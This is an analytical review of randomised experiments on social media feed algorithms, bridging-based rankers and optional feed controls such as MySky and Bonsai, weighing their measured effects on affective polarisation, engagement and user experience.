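X offers both a ranked feed and a chronological one, which allowed researchers to test its algorithm without altering any posts. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to stay on one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They assigned people to feeds at random, regardless of which one they had used before, so they could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off.

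Turning the algorithm on shifted political opinions to the right. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and to dislike Ukraine's president. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index combining all the opinion questions. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction.

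The likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It showed more conservative content than the chronological feed did, and people who had just switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. People still follow those accounts when they return to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this could explain why Meta's users did not change when they lost the algorithm, since it had already shaped whom they followed. They acknowledge that the explanation may instead be that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study react differently.

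Their explanation works better for opinions than for affective polarisation. An index of partisanship and affective polarisation did not change when people turned the algorithm off or when they turned it on, with estimates of 0.002 and −0.004 standard deviations. If the Meta experiments had missed a lasting effect of the algorithm on polarisation, switching it on should have revealed some of that effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are too rigid to change in a few weeks. Yet those feelings did change within a week in the experiment on hostile posts, so the content of the new feed must matter too.

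The experiment also shows that a feed can change what people think about a war without making them more hostile to their political opponents, so platforms should not use affective polarisation as their only test of political influence.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest independent test of new rankings is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, and a panel of academics judged the entries. The team tested three of the winners alongside two simpler rankers it had chosen itself. One of the simpler rankers promoted posts with bridging language, and the other also demoted toxic posts. The three winning rankers tested were the one that favoured posts with approval from both parties, the one that added news, and one that replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that challenged readers' stereotypes, such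 as one in which a well-known liberal expressed doubts about immigration.

The browser extension intercepted posts from Facebook, X and Reddit before they reached the screen and sent them to the team's server, which returned the altered feed. It also sent the control group's posts to the server and back, so that a slower feed would not distort the comparison. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the US presidential election. Participants answered surveys when they joined, just before the election and in mid-January. The five rankers started at different times, so participants had used them for roughly three to four months by the last survey.

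The table compares each ranker's results with the control group's. Asterisks mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in twenty.

| Ranker | Polarisation index (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging language | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
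| Promote bridging language, demote toxic posts | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenge stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Seek approval from both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add news | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as published | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.37* | +0.32* | −0.20* |

In the analysis the team had committed to in advance, which combined all five rankers, the polarisation index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The familiar figure, a 1.5-point narrowing of the thermometer gap between the parties, is less certain. Its 95% interval runs from about −3.0 to just above zero, so it is significant only at the looser 10% level. The gap seems to have narrowed about equally because people felt warmer towards the other party and less warm towards their own, but neither change was significant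 separately.

All five estimates point towards lower polarisation, and Stray's team takes this as a sign that many different rankings could work. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because each ranker's users were compared with the same control group. If that group became a little more polarised by chance, all five rankers would appear to reduce polarisation.

Only two rankers had significant effects of their own. Adding news reduced the index by 0.044 standard deviations, and promoting bridging language while demoting toxic posts reduced it by 0.042. Promoting bridging language without demoting anything reduced it by only 0.015. The difference between the two bridging rankers could easily be chance, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't establish that demotion accounts for most of the reduction, although the earlier success with hostile posts on X makes that plausible.

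Time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit but rose on X by 0.32 minutes a day, about a tenth of the three minutes that participants typically spent there on their computers. The mixed result surprised the team, because if platforms already rank posts to keep people scrolling, any other order should reduce use. The researchers do not know why time on X rose.

The published averages for all five rankers match, almost to the last digit, the paper's separate results for the two bridging-language rankers alone. A simple average of the five would put the gain on X at only 0.13 minutes. The 0.32-minute gain is therefore safer to read as a result for those two rankers, particularly since people given the ranker based on approval from both parties spent half a minute a day less on X. Across the three platforms together, the published estimate is a loss of about 0.19 minutes a day, or 2%, which is significant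 only at the 10% level. The paper's title refers to reducing polarisation "without sacrificing engagement", which is roughly accurate for most of the rankers, but the results do not show that better rankings make people use social media more.

The altered feeds also made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations overall. The team measured this by asking whether participants had recently learned something useful, felt a meaningful connection with others, been negatively affected, or seen something bad for the world on each platform. The decline was mainly among people whose rankers added news or challenged stereotypes. Both rankers added posts from accounts that people had not chosen to follow. The ranker that promoted bridging language and demoted toxic posts did not significantly worsen people's experience, which makes it the most promising of the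 five for a platform to try.

The team found no significant effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people who saw extra news. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The fall in polarisation is a modest achievement without more empathy or less support for violence, and a platform should not advertise it as a cure for political conflict.

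### Why some experiments found effects

The experiments differ in what they changed, for how long, and where.

| Experiment | Platform | Change | Length of treatment | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, Malhotra and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Chronological order | Three months | No detectable effect |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | Fewer like-minded sources | Three months | No detectable effect |
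| Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues | Facebook, Instagram | Untrustworthy sources removed | Three months | No detectable effect |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | Hostile posts demoted | One week | Other party rated 2.1 points warmer |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | Algorithm turned on or off | Seven weeks | No detectable effect |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | Five new rankers | Three to four months | Gap 1.5 points smaller |

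The length of the experiments does not explain why their results differed. The shortest experiment found one of the clearest effects, while altering Facebook feeds for three months had no measurable effect.

The kind of change the researchers made explains more. Chronological order and the demotion of like-minded sources change how many hostile posts people see only as a side effect. In the like-minded experiment, people saw just 1.24 fewer uncivil posts a day. In the experiment on hostile posts, participants viewed 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile, and the altered feed removed about 15 of those. The two teams defined hostility differently, so the comparison is rough, but a tenfold difference in the reduction could well matter. Stray similarly argues in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that Meta's researchers mostly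 tested other kinds of change, including more content from the other side rather than more bridging content from it.

The result for added news fits less well. On X, news organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the ranked one, so people who turned the algorithm off saw much more news. The increase was at least as large as the added-news ranker was allowed to make, yet their polarisation did not change. Perhaps balanced, reliable outlets matched to a reader's interests work better than the news the reader already follows. Or the added-news result may partly be luck, since it is only one of five. Another experiment with that ranker would help to settle this.

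The platform probably matters too. In the experiment on hostile posts on X, politics made up about a third of what participants saw, against about 7% for the median Facebook user, so there was much more political content for a new ranking to reorder. When Stray's team excluded everyone who had used X before their treatment began, the estimated fall in polarisation shrank from 0.027 to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer significant. The smaller sample explains part of the lost significance, but there is still little direct evidence that these rankers work on Facebook or Reddit alone. Ranking changes on X don't always have an effect either, since turning its algorithm on or off did not change polarisation.

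A ranking change seems to reduce affective polarisation when it targets the hostility of posts and when people's feeds contain enough politics for this to make a difference. The evidence for this comes mainly from one experiment with hostile posts and one ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

### Small effects, desktop computers and volunteers

The effects in these experiments are small, but Stray's team argues that the similarity of its 1.5-point result to the 2.1 points from the experiment on hostile posts and the 0.96 points from Levy's Facebook experiment suggests that the effect is real. This is reasonable, although the 2.1 points measure warmth towards the other party and the 1.5 points measure the gap between the parties.

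The team also expects a larger effect if a platform adopts such a ranking for everyone, because the ranking would then also change what people share and write. This is possible, but the estimated effect should not include these further changes until someone tests them.

Their claims about how long the effect lasts are less consistent. The newsletter of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", but the paper argues that users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking, so the last survey probably captured its settled effect. If so, the effect on any one person has stopped growing, and compounding would have to come from changes in what other people post. The effect may also last only as long as the altered feed.

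Another objection is that the extensions worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. Stray's team argues, probably rightly, that this makes their estimate too low, because participants still saw the old ranking on their phones. If half of a person's use was on a computer, and the effect grew in proportion to use, changing the phone feed as well would raise the effect from 1.5 points to 3. But the effect may not grow in proportion, and people may read differently on a small screen.

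The lack of phone data is a bigger problem for the findings about time spent. Someone who disliked the new Facebook feed on her laptop could open Facebook on her phone instead, and the extension would record only that she had left. It would also miss any extra time she spent on X on her phone. To know whether a new ranking hurts its business, a platform would have to measure use on every device.

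Finally, few people were willing to let researchers alter their feeds for months. The Challenge's recruiters screened about 255,000 people. About 91,000 were eligible, 17,000 installed the extension, fewer than 10,000 kept it for a week and 3,739 completed the last survey. The researchers report that people dropped out at similar rates whether or not their feeds had changed, and that the results barely differ if they count people who kept the extension for at least two days or at least two weeks.

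This answers the worry that dropouts created a false effect, but it does not show that the public would respond like the participants. People who accept payment to install research software may tolerate an odd feed better than most, and 62% of this sample leaned Democratic. The estimated effect was about the same for Democrats and everyone else, which is somewhat reassuring. The Meta researchers had less of this problem because they could invite people on Facebook and weight their answers to match its users.

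A platform could remove most of these doubts by giving a random share of its users a new ranking on all their devices, without asking them to install anything. No platform has yet published such a test of bridging. Several members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, which will let people on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, use feeds of this kind on their phones as well. But users will have to choose those feeds, so GreenEarth will provide more evidence about optional tools than about a new default.

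## How optional tools work and what trials found

Optional tools let people see the balance of their own reading, compare coverage from different outlets, visit someone else's feed, or set what their own feed favours. Researchers know a fair amount about how people use these tools, but much less about whether the tools reduce dislike of the other party, because most trials did not measure it.

### Seeing the balance and comparing coverage

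The simplest tool shows people what they have been reading. PolitEcho, which appeared around the 2016 US election, let people explore their own echo chambers on social media. In 2013 Munson, Lee and Resnick tested a browser widget that summarised the political lean of a user's reading. Liu and colleagues cite it as evidence that people can use such a display to read more widely, and note that liberals and conservatives responded differently.

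A display can also correct what people believe about their reading. In Liu's own experiment with a news recommender, people who had just voted on 30 political articles agreed that they had seen diverse perspectives. When the researchers showed some of them a chart of the articles' political leanings, that group's agreement dropped substantially. They had misjudged the mix after only about an hour of reading. But learning that their reading is lopsided may not change what people read next, let alone how they feel about the other party.

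Comparison tools show readers articles they are missing. Read Across the Aisle, from 2017, offered news from politically diverse sources, while Hi From the Other Side introduced political opponents to each other in person. Saveski and colleagues did not know of any study that tested whether any of these tools reduced animosity.

In 2010, Munson and Resnick gave people lists of articles that mostly agreed or mostly disagreed with their politics. Readers disliked the lists that mostly disagreed with them. The lists that mostly agreed with them satisfied some readers but not others, which suggests that some people avoid challenge while others look for variety. An optional comparison tool would probably attract mainly people who like variety.

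### Flipping the feed

Saveski's browser extension showed people a stranger's whole Twitter feed, not only the political news in it. The idea came from research on perspective-taking (imagining oneself in another person's position), which has reduced conflict between groups in other settings.

The extension put a "Flip my feed" button under the user's profile picture. Pressing it replaced the user's feed with one of 200 others, half of them belonging to left-leaning accounts and half to right-leaning ones. The researchers could not copy Twitter's own ranking, so they rebuilt each feed from the tweets of everyone the account followed, newest first. Users could like and reply to posts as usual, flip again, or go back to their own feed.

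The experiment began in early 2017 and covered 1,611 people whose politics the team could infer from links they had shared. It randomly varied whether each flip led to a like-minded or an opposing feed, and whether users saw an empathic prompt or plain instructions before their first flip. The empathic prompt, shown to half the users, was the line about a disagreement with a friend. After 50 tweets, the extension asked users to rate their agreement with four statements from 0 to 100. The table gives the estimated effects in points, with 95% intervals.

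| Statement | Opposing feed, compared with like-minded | Empathic prompt, compared with plain |
|---|---|---|
| The feed differs from what I usually see | +26.1 (16.2 to 35.9) | −4.2 (−15.7 to 7.3) |
| I learned something new | +8.8 (−0.9 to 18.5) | +3.2 (−8.2 to 14.4) |
| I can understand why people hold these views | −11.2 (−21.3 to −1.3) | +6.7 (−5.1 to 18.4) |
| I would like to talk to the feed's owner | +16.4 (5.3 to 27.4) | +15.9 (2.9 to 28.8) |

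Users spent 27 seconds (29%) longer on opposing feeds, so a typical visit lasted about two minutes instead of a minute and a half. They also clicked on, liked or shared 37% more posts, though the increase was only from about 0.3 to 0.4 per visit. Saveski and colleagues suggest that the posts' novelty made people curious.

Opposing feeds did not improve understanding. People scored them 11.2 points lower on understanding than like-minded feeds. This isn't evidence that the visit did harm, because most people find it easier to understand views they already share, and the team did not ask users beforehand how well they understood their opponents.

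The prompt's effect is harder to interpret. Averages for everyone who saw it should cover both kinds of feed, but the paper gives the same figure, 15.9 points, for the prompt's effect on wanting to talk, both overall and among people shown a like-minded feed. The other figures in the right-hand column therefore probably describe like-minded feeds too. If so, the prompt raised understanding by 6.7 points for like-minded feeds and by 7.9 points for opposing ones, a figure the paper reports separately. Only the 7.9-point increase is statistically significant, but the two figures are so close that the prompt may just have made people more generous towards any stranger.

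People who had seen the prompt also found opposing feeds 10.3 points less unfamiliar, which Saveski and colleagues think may partly explain why they understood them better. The prompt did not clearly make people keener to talk to opponents. Interest in talking rose among those shown a like-minded feed, perhaps because interest in talking to opponents was already high.

The experiment gives some support to adding an empathic prompt to a tool like this, but it can't show that the tool reduces affective polarisation, because the team did not use a feeling thermometer. Someone can understand why people vote for the other party and still dislike them. Everyone also flipped at least once, and there was no comparison group of people who kept their own feeds, so the results compare different versions of the experience and don't measure the effect of having the button.

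The participants were unusual as well. Most of them probably came through media coverage and word of mouth, and 91% leaned left, at a time when many on the left wanted to understand why people had voted for Donald Trump. Saveski and colleagues argue that volunteers like these are the right people to study because a platform would offer the button as an option, and a small, committed group might be enough to reduce tension. That is a fair reason to study volunteers, but a permanent button on Twitter would attract different people than an extension that was in the news just after an election did.

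### Choosing what the feed favours

Most of the new tools let people adjust their own feeds. Meta's Your Algorithm lets users opt in or out of topics (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026). The newsletter platform Substack introduced controls for seeing more or less video, prioritising longer writing and muting keywords (*You told us you wanted more control over your feed*, 2026). Someone tired of political arguments could use these tools to see less about immigration, but a topic filter would remove thoughtful posts along with insulting ones.

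MySky has a control for this difference. GreenEarth, a project from members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team, now runs the feed on Bluesky. It had more than 60,000 daily users when it took its present name in August 2026 (Stray, 2026, *GreenEarth is now MySky*). Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta, a researcher at Georgetown University, explain MySky's settings in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026).

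Users first choose what share of posts comes from each source. In the article's example, 30% come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from popular posts elsewhere. Raising one share lowers the others. Users can also choose how far back the feed looks, from a few hours to a week.

MySky then gives each post one score for how likely the user is to engage with it and another for how constructive it is. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026), the constructiveness score builds on Perspective's ratings of bridging language and is lower for posts with scapegoating, moral outrage or toxicity. Strong disagreement can still count as constructive. Finally, MySky spaces out repeated authors and topics. A panel headed "Why Am I Seeing This?" explains each post's position.

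According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, an article by Stray, the engagement and constructiveness scores have equal weight unless the user changes the weights. With equal weights, a post about school funding that scores 0.5 for engagement and 0.8 for constructiveness would rank above an insulting post that scores 0.9 and 0.1.

| Weights chosen by the user | Insult | School funding | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
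| Engagement 0.5, constructiveness 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 | School funding |
| Engagement 0.8, constructiveness 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.56 | Insult |

A user can therefore turn MySky into a bridging feed or into something close to an ordinary one.

Stray's evidence for MySky's effect on polarisation comes from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which tested other rankers. The one most similar to MySky promoted bridging language and demoted toxic posts, and it reduced polarisation slightly. But the researchers assigned it to people, who could not adjust it, and unlike MySky, it did not give engagement half the weight when sorting posts. People who choose MySky may also respond differently. The result is a good reason to test MySky, but it doesn't show how much MySky itself would reduce polarisation.

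One way to test it would be to randomly assign new users different starting weights and later ask how they feel about the other party. Outsiders could help, since Stray writes in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* that he wants the project to provide an algorithm anyone can study. The starting weights may matter more than the sliders. In *How does the design of social media content controls shape users choice*, an online experiment on filters for sensitive content, people tended to keep their first choice even when a default had influenced it.

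Bonsai, the Princeton tool that Schwarz wrote about in April 2026, gives people even more control. Users describe the feed they want in ordinary words, and a large language model suggests sources and rules about what to include or limit. Once the user has edited these suggestions, the model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules and removes those that score 0. Bonsai then ranks the rest by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the user picks. It does not learn from what users like or spend time on, so they can reply to an infuriating post without being shown more like it.

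In a study by El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (*Bonsai*, 2025), 15 Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, used the Bonsai tool for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. The tool mostly did what they asked. Annotators checked a sample of posts against the users' instructions and rated 70% as relevant and 7% as posts that Bonsai should have excluded.

Making a feed took effort, however. Four participants worked on theirs and thought it worthwhile. Five were content with their first attempt and hardly touched it again. The other six were disappointed with their first feeds and either gave up or built another. One participant was pleased with the results but still complained about the work: "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control."

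Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds*, tried to make this easier with Pilot, which puts controls inside the Bluesky feed so that people can adjust it as they browse. Their user study suggests that Pilot gave people a greater sense of agency, which people may value for its own sake. Neither this study nor the one by El Malki and colleagues measured hostility, so the latter is mainly useful for showing what people ask for when they can have almost any feed.

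### Sliders for topic and political stance

Liu and colleagues tested political controls more directly in an experiment from September to December 2021. They recruited 102 American voters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Half could only vote articles up or down. The other half could also use sliders to set how much they saw on each of 11 topics, such as abortion or taxes, and which political stance the articles took. Everyone voted on 30 articles, which took about an hour.

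The system scored each article as follows:

score = λ × predicted approval + (1 − λ) × (topic match + stance match) ÷ 2.

Predicted approval is the probability that the user will vote for the article, which the system estimates from its wording and the user's earlier votes. The topic and stance matches measure how well the article fits the user's settings, which at first came from a questionnaire. The researchers set λ at 0.4, so predicted approval had 40% of the weight, and topic and stance had 30% each.

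Suppose an article about taxes has a predicted approval of 0.7, a topic match of 0.6 and a stance match of 0.2. Its score is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the user moves the tax slider towards the article's stance and the stance match rises to 0.8, the score becomes 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.70. The user has moved the article up without voting for a series of similar ones.

The researchers looked at the 200 articles ranked highest for each person before and after the session. Each article had a political rating from −2 (extreme liberal) to +2 (extreme conservative). Extremeness was the average distance of the ratings from zero. Diversity, on a scale from 0 to 1, measured how evenly the articles were spread over the five ratings. Some invented lists of ten articles show how the two measures differ.

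| Ten articles | Extremeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| All extreme liberal | 2 | 0 |
| Five extreme liberal, five extreme conservative | 2 | 0.43 |
| Two with each of the five ratings | 1.2 | 1 |
| All centrist | 0 | 0 |

Someone who swaps a list of extreme liberal articles for a list of centrist ones makes her reading much milder but no more varied.

To see whether the sliders affected people differently, Liu and colleagues split the participants into thirds by how extreme their first recommendations were. The next table shows how much extremeness changed in each third. The changes without sliders in the middling and extreme thirds are calculated from the other published figures.

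| First recommendations | Change with sliders | Change without sliders | Difference | One-tailed p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.28 | 0.034 |
| Middling | −0.43 | −0.12 | −0.31 | 0.023 |
| Extreme | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.39 | 0.024 |
| Everyone | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.103 |

People with sliders moved to milder articles if they had started with middling or extreme ones, and to slightly more extreme articles if they had started with mild ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may be looking for a "sweet spot". Any group picked for its high or low starting scores is likely to move somewhat towards the middle by chance, with or without sliders. But among people who started with extreme articles, those without sliders did not move towards the middle.

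These results are still fragile. Each third had only 34 people, about 17 with sliders and 17 without. The researchers also used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference in only one direction and so halve the p-value. Such tests are hard to justify here because the researchers had predicted that sliders would make some people's articles more extreme and others' less so. Doubling the p-values gives 0.068 for the mild group, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level, and 0.046 and 0.048 for the other two, which only just are. None of the differences meets the paper's stricter threshold of 0.0125, which allows for testing four measures.

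The system also opened the slider settings page after every five articles and whenever someone voted down three in a row, so the sliders were not completely optional. People who had to find the page in a menu would use it less, so any effect on a real platform would probably be smaller. Participants with sliders said they enjoyed the system less but felt better informed about how news recommendations work. The experiment measured what the system was ready to recommend and did not ask how people felt about the other party.

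### When people can filter out toxic politics

A control can also change how people judge the same posts. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) asked people to evaluate posts from a fictional platform. Half the participants could choose to filter out toxic political content, but both groups then saw identical posts.

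People who could choose the filter were more satisfied with the platform, but those who chose it rated the posts as more hostile than similar people who had not had the option. The researchers attribute this to higher expectations. Someone who has asked for a calm feed may see a sarcastic post as a failure of the filter, when she would otherwise have scrolled past it. People may also have given harsh ratings to teach the algorithm what they didn't want.

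The result depends on how well the researchers identified similar people. Those who choose a toxicity filter are probably already more sensitive to hostile posts, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate the effect. The result also describes a filter that leaves the posts unchanged, whereas a working filter would remove some of the worst ones.

A follow-up experiment suggests that even a working filter might disappoint people. Participants who saw only positive posts rated them as more hostile than did participants who saw both positive and negative ones. Without nastier posts for comparison, mildly irritating ones may stand out. Bonsai's users also had high expectations, and wanted their feeds to follow their instructions closely because they had put work into them.

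This could be one advantage of a ranking change. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' study became slightly warmer towards the other party. They had not asked for a calmer feed, so they had less reason to check whether they had got one. The comparison is only suggestive, because Alqabandi and colleagues measured how hostile posts seemed, not how people felt about their opponents. Someone could find a feed ruder than they had hoped and still end up disliking the other party less.

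### Paying people to see the other side

Some researchers have paid people to look at opposing content, which avoids studying only those who would volunteer for a tool. In an experiment published in 2018, Christopher Bail and colleagues paid Twitter users to follow an automated account that retweeted influential people from the other political side. According to a summary by Saveski and colleagues, Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative, while Democrats did not change.

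This result suggests that more contact with opposing views does not always help. But it concerned people's political views, so it does not show that Republicans came to dislike Democrats more. Guess and Coppock found no sign of such a backfire in a series of survey experiments published in 2020. The source may also matter. In a 2021 experiment by Spitz, Abu-Akel and West, opposing views from experts pushed people further apart on the issue, while the same kind of message from celebrities made no difference. Results from a bot that retweets prominent partisans are therefore a poor guide to how people would respond to posts by ordinary supporters of the other party.

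A 2018 experiment by Guess, Barberá and colleagues, published in 2021 as *The Consequences of Online Partisan Media*, did ask about feelings towards the parties. The researchers offered people an incentive to make either the left-leaning HuffPost or the right-leaning Fox News their browser's home page, and to subscribe to its Facebook page. They found no significant change in feelings, but trust in mainstream media fell, and the effect was detectable up to a year later. Because the researchers assigned the outlets at random, some participants got one from their own side, so the experiment tested partisan news in general as well as opposing views. Once people had set the home page, it worked like a default, appearing whenever they opened the browser.

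These experiments are weak evidence about voluntary tools because payment changes who takes part, so the average effect they measure can differ from the effect on people who would choose to use a tool. Suppose one person in ten is curious about the other party and would feel 4 points warmer toward it after reading its posts, while the other nine would feel 1 point colder. Paying all ten to read the posts would make them 0.5 points colder on average. A button that only the curious person pressed would make that person 4 points warmer and leave the others unchanged.

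Payment also changes how people read. Someone paid to follow an account may feel obliged to keep reading posts that annoy her, and may resent it, or she may take the money and ignore the posts. Levy's Facebook experiment, in which people could accept or decline an offer to follow opposing outlets, found a small reduction in affective polarisation. Having that choice could explain why the result differed from the browser experiment's, but the studies also differed in their outlets and in many other ways.

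Paid exposure may be more informative about ranking changes, but even that comparison is imperfect because platforms don't pay users to keep reading.

### Whether control narrows the view

People who control their feeds can use that control to shut out their opponents, though some tools allow this more than others. The "Flip my feed" button sometimes led to a like-minded stranger's feed, but it didn't change the user's own. Stance sliders and written instructions let users make their feeds as one-sided as they want.

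Some of Bonsai's users narrowed their feeds. One wanted trustworthy and neutral sources, would accept "a bit of liberal bias" and ruled out conservative outlets. Users asked Bonsai to filter out or reduce something in 15 of the 36 feeds, and in a few cases that was politics. Others used the tool to widen their reading, and one was pleased to find articles from newspapers they didn't usually follow. Another participant felt uncomfortable writing down rules about which news to see, but admitted that an ordinary feed creates an echo chamber anyway. The study had 15 participants, nearly all academics, so it can show that people use Bonsai both to narrow and to widen their feeds, but not which is more common.

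Liu's experiment provides better evidence because it included people without sliders. The diversity of people's articles fell by 0.17 with sliders and by 0.16 without them, a difference that could easily be chance. Diversity fell more with sliders than without among people who started with the most varied articles (0.37 versus 0.24), but less among those in the middle (0.12 versus 0.27). Both of these differences are also uncertain.

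The objection is right that giving users control does not make them read more widely, but it does not account for how much their reading narrows without that control. On this evidence, sliders have little overall effect on the narrowing.

A narrower feed is also not necessarily more hostile. For people with sliders, articles became milder on average, even as they became less varied. Milli and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. Nyhan and colleagues detected no effect when they cut like-minded sources, which makes it less likely that a modest loss of variety would make people much more hostile, but does not rule it out.

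The greater worry is that a minority might use the controls to find angrier material. In Liu's experiment, people who started with mild articles moved slightly towards angrier ones, and a MySky user can turn constructiveness down and rank posts by engagement. Designers can limit one-sidedness by choosing which controls to offer. The ranking controls that Stray and DiResta show for MySky cover engagement, constructiveness and the amount of politics, with no slider for left or right. But AT Protocol reports that MySky will soon let people describe their ideal feed in their own words, as Bonsai does. Users could then ask for thoughtful posts from the other party or exclude its posts entirely.

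## Measuring each lever separately

Saveski and colleagues call for experiments on the "relative merits and drawbacks" of each approach, such as a new ranking or a button for opposing views. They do not spell out why the two need separate measurements. The case for it is that they reach different people, work through different causes, and place different burdens on different parties. If so, a platform that introduced both in the same month and then checked whether its users had become less hostile could not tell which one to keep. There is a serious objection to each step in this argument.

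### The argument and its objections

Unlike a ranking change, which reaches nearly everyone who opens the app, an optional tool reaches only the people who use it, and they may not use it often. Users of the feed-swapping extension made 3.14 swaps on average. About half of those swaps led to an opposing feed, where people stayed for around two minutes, so a typical user spent roughly three minutes in total on an opposing feed. People in the longer ranking trials, by comparison, had altered feeds for months.

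Reach depends more on the design than on whether the platform changes the ranking or offers an optional tool. About half of the people to whom Levy offered subscriptions to opposing outlets accepted, far more than a button hidden in a menu would attract. A prominent tool could even reach more people than a new ranking on a tab that few users open. This is a reason to report how the platform made the offer alongside the number of people who took it up, while still keeping separate figures for the two levers.

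The claim about different causes is harder to prove. A ranking change shifts attention without the reader doing anything. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed that shows users only the influential accounts they have already retweeted. Engagement falls on average and spreads more evenly across those accounts, because the software no longer concentrates attention on the ones that similar users favour. This change doesn't require users to become more curious, whereas a tool for finding opposing views depends on their curiosity.

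Ranking changes and optional tools both alter which posts people see, but choosing to see a post may also change its effect on polarisation. If it doesn't, researchers could measure the effect of each kind of post and ignore how it reached the user. The best evidence that choice matters is Alqabandi and colleagues' finding that people who had chosen a toxicity filter judged identical posts more harshly. They did not measure dislike of the other party, so an effect of choice on polarisation is plausible but unproven, and measuring the two levers separately is one way to test for it.

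Ranking changes and optional tools differ in how much platforms lose and how much effort users must make. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) collects evidence on what platforms lose when they stop ranking by predicted engagement. In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Other ranking changes can have a smaller effect, since the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced time spent by only about 2%. A platform loses little from an optional tool if few people use it. Most of the effort falls on users, and sometimes on outsiders. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) describes how individual users on Bluesky build and maintain the custom feeds that others read.

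The platform strongly influences how well either lever works. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) draws on internal company documents made public through American lawsuits over harm to minors. TikTok's leadership approved new screen-time tools for minors and heavy users on condition that the tools reduced time on the app by no more than about 5%. An expert for the plaintiffs counted seven steps to change the settings. The documents come mainly from the plaintiffs' side, and the companies say they have not had a full opportunity to present their own evidence. Still, a platform that makes a tool hard to find and limits how well it may work shares responsibility for the result.

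This objection mainly weakens the idea that users are responsible for optional tools and platforms for rankings. The difference in costs remains. An evaluation can also address the objection by recording how many steps it takes to use a tool, whether the platform promotes it, and what limits the platform has set on its effect.

Suppose the new ranking and the button together narrow the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.7 points. The ranking might account for 1.5 points and the button for 0.2. Or the ranking might narrow the gap by 2.0 points while the button widens it by 0.3. The total is the same in both cases, but the platform should remove the button in the second and perhaps keep it in the first.

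Platforms can remove a button without changing the ranking, so they rarely have to accept or reject the whole package. They therefore need to know the effect of each lever, not just the combined effect. There is also good reason to test the levers together, because their separate effects may not add up to the combined effect if the levers affect each other.

### Average effects and effects on users

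Two measures from medical trials help compare the levers. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect on everyone offered something, whether or not they used it. A platform needs this measure to know how much a tool would change its whole user base. The treatment-on-the-treated effect is the average effect on those who took up the offer, which would matter more to someone deciding whether to try the tool.

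The effect on everyone offered a tool combines its effects on users and on people who decline:

average effect = uptake × effect on users + (1 − uptake) × effect on those who decline,

where uptake is the share of people offered the tool who use it. If the offer does nothing to those who decline, the second part is zero. That leaves:

intention-to-treat effect = uptake × treatment-on-the-treated effect.

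Suppose a tool makes its users 5 points less polarised, but only 4% of the people offered it use it. The average reduction among everyone offered the tool is then 0.2 points (4% × 5). A ranking change that reduced everyone's polarisation by 1.5 points, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's estimate, would have more than seven times the effect. The tool would need an uptake of 30% (1.5 ÷ 5) to match it.

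The next table shows the average effect, in points, for other combinations.

| Uptake | Tool moves users 2 points | Tool moves users 5 points | Tool moves users 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 4% | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 15% | 0.30 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
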